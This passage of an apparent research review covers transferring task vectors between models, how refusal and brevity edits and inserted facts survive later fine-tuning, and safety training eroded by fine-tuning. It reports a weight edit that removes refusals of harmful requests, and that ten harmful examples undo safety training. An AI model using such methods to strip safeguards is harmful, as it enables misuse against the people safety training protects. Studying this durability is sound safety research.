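Neither method works if the two models have layers of different sizes. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, get around this by matching the delta's effect on activations. Their method, THESEUS, runs the same inputs through both models and records what goes into and comes out of each layer. It then finds the rotation $T_{\text{in}}$ that best carries A's input activations onto B's, and a second rotation $T_{\text{out}}$ for the outputs. The delta for B is

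$$\delta_B = T_{\text{out}}^\top\,\delta_A\,T_{\text{in}}$$

(The paper prints the transposes the other way round, which doesn't fit the matrix sizes it gives.) For layers of equal size, a permutation is a special case of this kind of rotation. Unlike a permutation, a rotation can also match one unit in A to a blend of several in B. When B is wider, the formula places the delta in the part of B's space that best matches A's, without changing the delta's overall size.

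The group first moved deltas from a standard CLIP model to a wider one. Over eight image tasks, the wider model averaged 58.8% without the deltas, 64.6% when THESEUS used one batch of 32 images to transfer them, and 69.5% when it used 50 batches. Fine-tuning the wider model directly gave 90.4%. Random deltas moved through the same rotations had almost no effect.

THESEUS also raised the score of a model with twice as many layers from 73.6% to 80.2%, even though its method for matching layers was crude. The method inserted averaged layers into the smaller model, and this step alone reduced that model's score to 8.5%.

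The main language test moved deltas from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large. The researchers froze T5-Large and trained a simple classifier on its activations for five tasks about how two pieces of text relate. With 640 training examples, the delta raised the average score from 57.9% to 79.9%. With 3,200 examples, it raised the score from 81.9% to 85.8%, so the delta helped much more when there was less labelled data. These scores measure how useful the activations are to a new classifier, which is an easier test than making a model show a new behaviour by itself.

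THESEUS needs inputs but no labels to compute its rotations. Its main results relied on a labelled validation set to choose the delta's strength, but in a separate test it scored 71.2% at full strength and 73.3% at double strength. GradFix fell from 54.5% at full strength to 36.1% at double strength, as expected from a method whose guarantee holds only for small steps.

### Matching gradients as well

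Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, improved on THESEUS by looking at how fine-tuning builds a delta. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a layer's weights by

$$-\eta\, g^\top x$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $x$ is the layer's input activations and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at its output. A delta is a sum of such products. Son and colleagues therefore align activations on the input side and gradients on the output side. Their method, BiCo, needs labelled examples to compute the gradients, but no search for the right strength.

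They compared all the methods on one pair of CLIP models over eight image tasks, giving the methods that use data five examples per class. The last column gives the change as a share of the gain from direct fine-tuning.

| Change to the target model | Task data needed | Accuracy | Share of fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 62.2 | 0% |
| Plain addition | none | 54.2 | −26% |
| TransFusion | none | 63.7 | 5% |
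| THESEUS | inputs | 68.9 | 22% |
| GradFix | labelled examples | 70.8 | 28% |
| BiCo | labelled examples | 80.0 | 58% |
| Direct fine-tuning | full labelled dataset | 92.9 | 100% |

It is not settled whether GradFix or THESEUS performs better, since THESEUS scores slightly higher in its own paper with the same number of examples (73.7% against 73.3%). The gap between these two methods and TransFusion is much larger in both papers.

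So aligning the models first helps a delta transfer, but reordering units recovers only a small part of what the source model learned in fine-tuning. The better methods also use information about the task, so it is hard to tell how much of their gain comes from the old delta and how much from the new examples. For BiCo, moving a random delta through the same maps would help separate the two.

All of these tests used classification except one, in which THESEUS moved a summarisation delta between T5 models. None of the tests involved moving a refusal delta or a harmful one. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) comes closer to current practice by moving LoRA adapters between model families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. It aligns the main directions of the two models' weights and uses no training data.

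### Low barriers between separate language models

Language models have more symmetries than reordering. An attention head compares tokens by multiplying a query matrix with a key matrix, and for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(XW_QM)\,(XW_KM^{-\top})^\top = XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top$$

Applying $M$ to the queries and reversing its effect in the keys therefore leaves the head's behaviour unchanged, although some ways of encoding word order restrict the choice of $M$. In many transformers, one can also rotate the activations that pass from layer to layer, as long as every layer uses the same rotation. A search over permutations misses these equivalent versions.

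Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use these symmetries to connect separately trained language models. They first match the models by weight similarity, then adjust both by gradient descent to lower the loss of mixtures along the line between them. The adjustments change the models' weights but not what either model computes. The table gives loss barriers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

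| Pair of models | Barrier before | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Matching by weight similarity alone lowered the barrier for the smallest pair in the table only to 6.04, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on text. The Pythia pairs were also relatively easy, because one model in each pair trained on the Pile dataset and the other on a deduplicated copy. The Hugging Face models trained on different datasets, and their barrier of 0.55 corresponds to about 73% higher perplexity.

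Even the barrier of 0.18 understates how much the loss rises between the two models. Li and Shen trained the adjustments on WikiText and measured the barrier on its test set. This training can improve mixtures of the two models but not the originals, because the adjustments don't change what the originals compute. For the 6.9-billion-parameter pair, perplexity was about 13 at both ends of the line between the models, 9.7 near one end and 15.7 in the middle. The rise in loss is 0.48 when measured from the lowest point on the line instead of the ends.

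Merging also weakens other abilities. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 83.9% on one set of science questions, and the merged model scored 64.4%. On another set, where guessing would score about 25%, the score fell from 56.7% to 37.2%. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText does not yet mean that a merged model keeps its abilities.

They do not test whether a delta made on one model works on the other, and neither do Kiss and colleagues or Ito and colleagues. The papers that do move deltas do not report the loss barriers between large language models. It is therefore unknown whether lowering the barrier between two large language models makes their deltas transferable.

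The models are public, so this could be tested by aligning a pair with Li and Shen's method, fine-tuning one model and adding the delta to the other. If a lower barrier improves transfer, deltas should transfer better between the aligned Pythia models than between the aligned OLMo models. Comparing these results with those from rotating the delta with THESEUS, without aligning the models first, would show whether a low barrier improves transfer beyond what matching activations achieves.

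## Behaviour edits written into the weights and then trained over

An edit that stays in its own model avoids the problem of mismatched units, but later training can still cancel its effect. Glass and colleagues tested how well their refusal and brevity edits survive two ordinary kinds of further training in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training could change every weight, which they consider the worst case for an edit.

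### How the brevity edit works

To find a direction for brevity, Glass and colleagues gave each model prompts that call for long answers, such as a request to explain the stock market. They ran the prompts with and without an instruction to be very brief, and recorded each layer's activations just before the model answered. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives the direction $d$, as described at the start. The edit adds $a\,dd^{\top}W$ to each matrix $W$ that it changes.

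Suppose $d$ is (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix outputs (1, 2) for some prompt. The output's component along $d$ is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. With $a = 0.5$, the edit adds half of that, 1.1, along $d$, so the output becomes (1.66, 2.88) and the component becomes 3.3. The part of the output at right angles to $d$ does not change. If the component had been zero, the edit would have done nothing, so the edit can strengthen an existing tendency but can't create one.

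In early tests, applying the edit at full strength in every layer produced broken text. Glass and colleagues therefore ran an automatic search over 200 combinations of direction and layer strengths, looking for short answers and little change to the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They chose the least disruptive setting that cut answer length by more than 35%.

The final test used 300 long-answer prompts, each with an instruction to be brief. The results therefore show only how briefly a model answers when asked to be brief, not whether it tends to give short answers in general.

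### Answer length after further training

For supervised fine-tuning, Glass and colleagues trained the models to reproduce 262,144 example answers from OpenOrca. The other method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The table gives average answer length in tokens.

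| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 131.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 121.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | 111.6 |

As with refusals, preservation is the share of the edit's effect that remains after training. For Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, it is (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 4.0 / 13.7, or 0.29. Values above 1 mean that training shortened a model's answers further.

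Preservation averaged 0.73 after supervised fine-tuning, but no model scored near that average. The three Llama models scored between 1.00 and 1.22, Qwen scored 0.29 and SOLAR scored −0.03. Glass and colleagues attribute Qwen's low score partly to its brief answers before the edit, which make the ratio sensitive to small changes. This caution is fair, since Qwen's answers regained only about ten tokens. But the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's score is 0.20 to 0.36, so the reversal is not just noise. SOLAR lost the entire effect, even though its answers before the edit were much longer.

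After RLHF, preservation averaged 1.03. Some of this is due to RLHF itself, which also shortened the answers of most of the unedited models. When each edited model is compared with an unedited one that had the same training, about 86% of the original gap in answer length remained on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap shrank from 84.7 tokens to 53.9.

Glass and colleagues did not run the same control for supervised fine-tuning. Training on OpenOrca may therefore make SOLAR's answers longer with or without the edit, in which case part of the brevity edit might still be working. Likewise, the edit may not cause all of the Llama models' brevity.

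### Refusals after the same training

The second edit makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Glass and colleagues measured refusal rates on 100 harmful requests and used another language model to judge the answers.

| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
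| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect and RLHF undid 2%, measured against the unedited models before this training. Measured against unedited models given the same training, the average loss under supervised fine-tuning is about 62%. By this second measure, SOLAR kept about 30% of the effect, since the edited version refused 17 percentage points less often than the unedited one after fine-tuning. Its preservation by the first measure is −0.04, which suggests the effect was lost entirely, because fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79%.

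Qwen and SOLAR again did worst, but they also had a different version of the refusal edit, tuned to disturb other behaviour as little as possible. The refusal results alone therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the edit's version. However, all five models had the tuned kind of brevity edit, and Qwen and SOLAR were still the two outliers, so the cause is more likely something about these two models. Five models are too few to identify what it is.

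### How much of each edit remained in the weights

The most obvious way for a behaviour to return would be for training to reverse the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this with vector recovery, the measure described at the start as restoration. It compares the length of what a matrix writes along the edited direction at three stages:

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^{\top}W_{\text{trained}}\| - \|d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\|}{\|d^{\top}W_{\text{unedited}}\| - \|d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\|}$$

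Suppose $d^{\top}W$ is (3, 4) in the unedited model, with length 5, and a brevity edit of strength 0.2 makes it (3.6, 4.8), with length 6. If training then adds (−0.3, −0.4), the result is (3.3, 4.4), with length 5.5. Recovery is (5.5 − 6) / (5 − 6) = 0.5, which means training has undone half of the edit. If training instead adds (0.4, −0.3), an update of the same size but at right angles to the edit, the length becomes about 6.02 and recovery is −0.02, so training has undone none of the edit.

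Vector recovery stayed below 2% in all 20 runs. A second measure counts only the part of the update that points directly back along the edit. By that measure, training reversed 0.09% of the edit on average and at most 0.79%. The maximum came from the supervised refusal run on SOLAR, which also had the most behavioural recovery. Across all runs, however, vector recovery and behavioural recovery were not significantly correlated (correlation 0.23, p = 0.32). A moderate correlation could easily go undetected in only 20 runs, so the tiny size of the reversals is stronger evidence than the lack of a significant correlation.

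Training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the edited direction $d$ as along a random one, but most of this change did not undo the edit. In the six refusal runs on Llama models, the average cosine between the update along $d$ and the pattern that would undo the edit was 0.071, an angle of about 86 degrees.

Glass and colleagues conclude from this cosine that about 93% of the update along $d$ points away from the undoing axis. They seem to have subtracted 0.071 from 1, which does not give a share of the update. The share of a vector's squared length that lies along an axis is the square of the cosine, which here is 0.071², or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% is at right angles to the axis, so their conclusion is better supported than their figure suggests, at least for those six runs.

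They also attribute the low vector recovery to this near-right angle, which can't be correct for the same six runs. In the Llama models, the refusal edit leaves nothing along $d$, so $\|d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\|$ is zero and vector recovery in these runs measures only how long the update is. For example, if the unedited pattern was (3, 4) and training adds (0.08, −0.06) to the edited pattern of (0, 0), recovery is 0.1 / 5, or 2%, even though the update is at right angles to the original pattern. Recovery is low because training changed the weights along $d$ very little, and the angle makes the actual reversal even smaller.

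### How a behaviour can return while the edit stays

Training can undo an edit's effect without changing the edited matrices. Suppose the brevity edit raises a signal from 2 to 3, and a later layer multiplies that signal by 1 when setting the length of the answer. If training lowers the multiplier to 2/3, the signal contributes 2 again, as it did before the edit, though the edited matrix hasn't changed. Training could also change the input to the edited matrix, or strengthen some other signal, as in the three-weight refusal model at the start. Glass and colleagues measured only the two kinds of matrix they edited in each layer, so their figures would not show changes elsewhere.

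Even very small changes to a model's weights can affect its behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes training GPT-2 to prefer the harmless text in pairs of toxic and harmless text. Its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. The weights that promote toxic words remained but were less active, because many small changes in earlier layers had shifted their input.

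*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that the lower activity of those toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from shifts across many other neurons. A recovered behaviour may likewise depend on many small adjustments rather than a single new pathway.

Glass and colleagues did not identify what produces the recovered behaviour in their models, nor did they reapply the edit after training, which would show whether the behaviour still depends on the original direction. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give bad financial advice and tried to stop it from behaving badly on unrelated questions, the side effect that Betley and colleagues had found when training on insecure code. They identified 20 internal features in layer 20 of 32 that control this side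 effect, and penalised any increase in them during training. With the strongest penalty, bad behaviour on unrelated questions fell from 40% to 2.8% after one pass through the data, but it gradually returned when training continued.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then looked for how the behaviour had returned. It still returned when they froze all the layers after layer 20, so it did not need changes in those layers. When they replaced layer 20's activations with the original model's during generation, the behaviour disappeared, so the signal behind it must already be present by that layer. They searched layer 20 again and found other features that could produce the behaviour. Penalising these along with the first set kept the behaviour consistently lower during longer training. The model had apparently learned to use neighbouring features that the first penalty did not cover.

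This differs from a one-time edit to refusal, because the penalty was active throughout training and the behaviour was new to the model, whereas refusal existed before the edit. Two other results suggest that recovery would reuse existing parts of the network. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) disabled the half of a small model's neurons most closely tied to place names. The model's score for recognising names in text fell from 0.94 to 0.03, then rose to 0.92 after two passes of retraining. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had represented something similar. *Feature Drift* (2026) reports that ordinary chat training produces refusals largely by making existing features respond to harmful requests.

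### A few hundred opposing examples

Refusals make up an estimated 0.1% of the OpenOrca data, or roughly 260 examples, and the model saw each one once. Glass and colleagues argue that an edit degrades to the extent that training pushes against it, which would explain why supervised fine-tuning undid more of the refusal edit than of the brevity edit.

A few hundred examples can plausibly have this much influence. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took models with no safety training and trained them on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus some safety examples. Harmful answers became less common with 100 safety examples and much less common with 500 to 1,000. Training went through the data four times, but these models also had to learn to refuse for the first time.

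The brevity results fit the explanation less well. Glass and colleagues note that OpenOrca has few examples that directly contradict brevity, yet SOLAR lost the whole brevity effect and Qwen lost most of it. Any example answer longer than the model's own would push the model towards longer answers, even if the example includes no request for length. Glass and colleagues do not report how long the example answers are, so we can't conclude that the brevity edit faced little opposition.

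The refusal edit's losses also differed greatly between models trained on the same data, so the amount of opposing data can't be the only factor. Glass and colleagues did not vary that amount. The direct test would be to remove the refusals from OpenOrca and retrain, then repeat the training with increasing amounts added back. The edit's losses might not rise steadily as refusals are added. In experiments with maths fine-tuning in *DataRx* (2026), a small number of examples from one safety dataset greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again.

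### Why the two training methods can't be compared

Glass and colleagues warn against concluding from the 69% and 2% losses that RLHF weakens edits less than supervised fine-tuning does, because the two kinds of training differed in almost everything. Supervised fine-tuning took 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, while RLHF took about 420 steps on different data at a tenth of that rate.

Supervised fine-tuning showed the models about 260 written refusals, while RLHF used only the prompts, so a model could be rewarded for refusing only if it produced a refusal itself. The RLHF run involved about 107,500 answers, at 256 per step. If 0.1% of the prompts were harmful, as estimated for the dataset, about 108 of those answers were to harmful prompts. A model that refused 6% of these prompts, the average after the edit, would produce six or seven refusals in the whole run. Low scores for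 harmful answers would also discourage compliance, but they would not show the model what to write instead.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) conclude that reinforcement learning disturbs existing abilities less because of this reliance on a model's own outputs. They trained models on the same prompts with both methods, tried dozens of settings for each, and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills at the same level of new skill.

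In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in experiments that included two safety tests. They also found that lowering the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, though the model learned the new task less well. So the training method probably explains part of the difference between 69% and 2%, but the lower learning rate and the shorter run could also explain some. Neither of these controlled studies began with a weight edit.

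### Testing the edit by its effect

After supervised fine-tuning, the edit meant to suppress refusals was still more than 99% intact in Qwen's weights, but the model declined 86% of harmful requests. An edit meant to make a model safer could also stop working while remaining in the weights, so finding it there would not show that it still protects anyone.

Larger measures of weight change are not much better guides to behaviour. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that three such measures explained 34% to 58% of the variation in how much a model forgot, while the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. For language models, the output measure explained 71%, so it is useful there but does not replace testing the behaviour itself.

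Glass and colleagues recommend retesting an edited behaviour after every round of training. Where possible, they prefer to change the activations while the model runs, because one can compute a new direction after each round. But they also suspect that fine-tuning can leave a recovered behaviour that no longer depends on any single direction. If that happens, a new direction would not control it either.

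## Edited facts after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning data can easily weaken refusal or brevity because these behaviors affect the answers to many prompts. An edited fact affects far fewer answers, and fine-tuning data is unlikely to mention it, but training can still change it. For example, one model was edited to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After fine-tuning on unrelated questions, it said he worked in London.

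Cheng and colleagues report on 232 combinations of model, facts, editing method and training. They inserted 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into models including GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, then trained the models on 170,000 common-sense questions. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and direction of the weights separately.

### How the editing methods change a fact

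MEMIT treats one weight matrix in a feed-forward part as a memory. The matrix receives a list of activations that identifies the subject, called the key, and outputs another list that carries facts about it, called the value. For each new fact, MEMIT works out a value that would produce the new answer, then looks for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that gives this value for the subject's key. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, write the quantity to minimise as

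$$\|\Delta K_1 - E\|^2 + \|\Delta K_p\|^2 + \|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

$K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts, and $E$ holds the required changes in their values. The other terms penalise side effects on earlier edits ($K_p$) and on a sample of existing knowledge ($K_0$). MEMIT solves this for all the new facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

AlphaEdit replaces the last penalty with a restriction. It finds the directions that the keys of existing knowledge use most and removes them from the change. The remaining directions are called the null space. Suppose one row of the matrix is (2, 0), an existing fact has the key (1, 0) and a new fact has the key (1, 1). The row gives 2 for both keys, but it should give 5 for the new one. The smallest change that does this is to add (1.5, 1.5), which also moves the existing fact from 2 to 3.5. AlphaEdit instead adds (0, 3), which leaves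 the existing fact at 2. It also penalises large changes.

MEND's auxiliary network turns an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a fast, local edit, as *REPAIR* (2025) summarises it.

### Counting the edits that fail

Cheng and colleagues used two sets of facts. zsRE consists of real questions and answers, and an edit succeeds if the model produces the answer. CounterFact consists of false statements, and an edit succeeds if the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, which is an easier test to pass than zsRE's.

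They also define an edit flip ratio:

$$\text{flip ratio} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it}}{\text{all edits}}$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 edits work at first. After fine-tuning, 270 of them fail, and 20 of the 100 that had failed begin to work. The success rate falls from 90% to 65%, and the flip ratio is 270 / 1,000, or 27%. (In their text, Cheng and colleagues describe dividing by the successful edits only, which would give 30%.)

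Under either definition, the flip ratio can't be smaller than the fall in the success rate, but some published flip ratios are. For example, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success rate of 10,000 MEMIT edits from zsRE on GPT-J by about 30 points, but the reported flip ratio is 15.6%. The two numbers may come from different tests. Cheng and colleagues built on the editing toolkit EasyEdit. Its original scoring gives the model the correct earlier tokens and checks each next token, so a partly correct answer can earn partial credit. The flip ratio instead compares the probabilities of two whole answers.

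That can't explain the opposite mismatch on CounterFact, where GPT-J has a flip ratio of 22.4% although only 5.7% of the edits fail after fine-tuning. The success rates are safer to use.

### Losses after LoRA and full fine-tuning

The table gives success rates on zsRE. It omits Llama 2 with 1,000 MEMIT edits because one results table has identical rows for the two datasets and another table contradicts it. A summary table also swaps the LoRA and DoRA columns, so the LoRA figures here come from the detailed results.

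| Model and edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 by MEMIT | 99.07% | 88.79% | 97.95% |
| Llama 2, 100 by MEMIT | 86.03% | 76.30% | 22.67% |
| Llama 2, 1,000 by AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |
| Llama 2, 10,000 by AlphaEdit | 84.31% | 46.03% | 24.44% |

The fall from 93.23% to 50.45% understates the loss, because zsRE uses true answers and Llama 2 scores 45.61% with no edits at all, or 46.92% with no edits after LoRA. The 1,000 edits had therefore added about 48 points, of which fewer than 4 remained. On CounterFact, where an unedited Llama 2 scores about 11%, the same number of AlphaEdit edits fell from 99.10% to 52.40%, so nearly half the effect survived on that easier test. The LoRA run on zsRE otherwise succeeded, with the model averaging about 80% on the questions it was trained for, the same as an unedited model.

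Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning does the most harm to edits, but this ranking depends on one model, Llama 2. They report that full fine-tuning lowered edit success by an average of 38.1%, compared with 29% to 30% for LoRA and DoRA. The drop from full fine-tuning was 74.4% for Llama 2, 35.4% for GPT2-XL and 4.5% for GPT-J. Without Llama 2, the average drop is about 20% for full fine-tuning and about a third for LoRA and DoRA.

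Llama 2 seems to have lost far more than its edits during full fine-tuning. Afterward, its success rate on CounterFact was between 47% and 49% for every editing method and number of edits. Its score on related, unedited facts fell from between 69% and 86% to 52% or 53%. Both tests compare a true answer with a false one, so these scores are close to chance.

Full fine-tuning taught the edited models little about the new tasks. With 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE, Llama 2 averaged 36% on the common-sense questions and GPT-J averaged 37%, while guessing would score about 35%. The edits in the two models did fare differently, but one run damaged the model and the other taught it very little, so the difference is weak evidence of how edits survive competent full fine-tuning.

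### Whether AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile

On Llama 2, AlphaEdit's edits clearly survive fine-tuning less well than MEMIT's. After 100 CounterFact edits, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's score from 100% to 66% and MEMIT's only from 100% to 94%. Cheng and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across models, but on GPT2-XL with 1,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT dropped more (from 93% to 78%) than AlphaEdit (from 100% to 89%).

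Full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL removed AlphaEdit's edits but not MEMIT's, which appears to be stronger evidence. However, the results for 100 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE match those of the unedited, fine-tuned model to two decimal places on all three measures, so someone may have tested the unedited model by mistake.

Cheng and colleagues raise the possibility that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they sit in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, where later training can overwrite them. They did not test this directly. They did map the activations produced by editing prompts and fine-tuning prompts, using a method designed to keep similar activations close together. Such a map can show whether the two kinds of prompt produce similar activations, but not which directions in the weights training overwrites.

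The reasoning also has a problem, because a step of plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along the directions of its inputs. If the training data doesn't use a direction, training doesn't change an edit stored there. The table shows the new fact's output in the two-weight example, which should be 5.

| Later change | Smallest edit, weights (3.5, 1.5) | AlphaEdit, weights (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
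| None | 5 | 5 |
| Training returns the existing fact's output to 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Earlier layers change the new fact's key to (1, 0.5) | 4.25 | 3.5 |

The second row is the case Cheng and colleagues have in mind, and only AlphaEdit's edit survives there. The third row suggests a better version of their idea, which is that AlphaEdit loses more if training in earlier layers weakens the part of the key that existing knowledge doesn't share, because it relies entirely on that part. Real optimizers also rescale the step for each weight, which can spread changes into unused directions.

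Both versions assume that AlphaEdit's restriction has a large effect, but Yang and colleagues found that it has almost none. On Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen of more than 14,000 directions were used enough for AlphaEdit to remove them. Switching the restriction off barely changed AlphaEdit's success rates, while varying the penalty on large changes affected them a great deal. These tests did not cover later fine-tuning, and the restriction may remove more in Llama 2. Researchers could edit Llama 2 with the restriction switched off and repeat the LoRA training, which would rule out the null space as the cause if the edits were just as fragile.

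### Training only some of the layers

In a preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that edits to Llama 2 survived training in all layers better than training in only the unedited layers, even though the latter left the edited layers unchanged. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, the edit success rate was 90.55% after training in all layers, 60.30% after training in the unedited layers only, and 57.80% after training in the edited layers only.

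This comparison appears to mix two models. The all-layer scores, including those for paraphrased prompts and related facts, are identical to those the preprint gives elsewhere for GPT2-XL. For Llama 2, the detailed results give 56.90% after the same kind of all-layer training. The scores on related facts suggest that the other two runs did use Llama 2. If so, training only the unedited layers removed slightly fewer edits than training all layers, which is not surprising. With the same correction, the scores for 100 edits are 61% after training all layers, 66% after training only the edited layers and 72% after training only the unedited ones.

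The results for GPT-J don't have this problem. With 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE, edit success was 89.87% after training all layers and 86.39% after training only the unedited ones. On paraphrased prompts the two were almost equal (84.62% and 84.43%), so there is little sign that freezing the edited layers makes the edits survive less well. But freezing them didn't protect the edits either. As with the refusal edits, behaviour changed even though the edited matrices stayed the same.

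Freezing layers protected edits much better in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025). Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers after the 40th of its 48. The edits lasted as well as facts from pre-training. They trained every version to the same stopping point, so the edits did not survive because the model learned less. One likely reason is that everything before the edit stayed fixed, so the edited matrix received the same key. The unedited layers that Cheng and colleagues trained include some before the edit, which help to compute the key.

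### Edited facts compared with pre-trained ones

Wen and Zhang also compared how well edits and facts learned in pre-training survived fine-tuning. They removed training text that shared keywords with the edited prompts or their true answers, so the training data shouldn't have contradicted the edits. After training on 100,000 instruction examples, Llama 3 8B still gave 37% of the facts inserted by ROME, MEMIT's single-fact predecessor. It gave 63% of those inserted by fine-tuning one layer and 82% of those inserted by MALMEN, a method in the same family as MEND. About 82% of the pre-trained facts survived in each case.

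MALMEN's advantage may come partly from which layers it edits. Wen and Zhang applied it to the last six layers, ROME to layer 6 and the single-layer fine-tuning to layer 1. The results also depended on the training data. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits generally did worst after training on web text, film reviews or instructions, but best after training on short factual statements in the same format as the edits.

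Fine-tuning can undo an edit even when the model gives the edited answer a high probability. After ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, GPT-2 XL gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. After less than half a pass of fine-tuning on some web text, this fell to 29.7%, and after two passes the most likely answer was "Intel". Across the 50 edits, the model usually moved to a related word, as it did with Laurent Cars, and seldom returned to the correct answer.

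Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) presents evidence against this interpretation. A single mask on the weights could reverse many different edits, which suggests that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact by drawing attention to a stronger signal. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning weakens the new signal without removing whatever blocks the old one.

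### Edits designed to last

Some newer methods are designed to make edits more durable, though often against later edits rather than fine-tuning. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates AlphaEdit's restriction after each round to account for the facts just added. After 2,000 edits, accuracy on the first 100 had dropped by 2% with EvoEdit and by 53% with AlphaEdit. The 53% drop is hard to reconcile with *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), in which 99% of 2,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 3 8B succeeded, unless the two papers used tests of very different strictness. Suresh and Hariharan did find that performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

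*EtCon* (2025) follows each edit with reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to use the new fact in its own answers. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) comes closest to what the research on basins recommends, because it looks for weights at which the edit's loss stays low even after a small change in the most damaging direction. Such an edit should tolerate more fine-tuning than one that only makes the model assign the new fact a high probability. Wen and Zhang's procedure would test this well because it trains every edited model to the same stopping point and measures pre-trained facts as well as edits.

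## Safety training worn away by later fine-tuning

Safety training is also a change to a model's weights, and later fine-tuning can weaken it just as it weakens an edited fact. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this happens even when the new training data is harmless. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over ordinary instruction data. The datasets were Alpaca, the similar Dolly and, for Llama only, LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering uses the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the percentage that scored 5.

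| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8% and Llama to 50.0%, in Llama's case after only five training steps.

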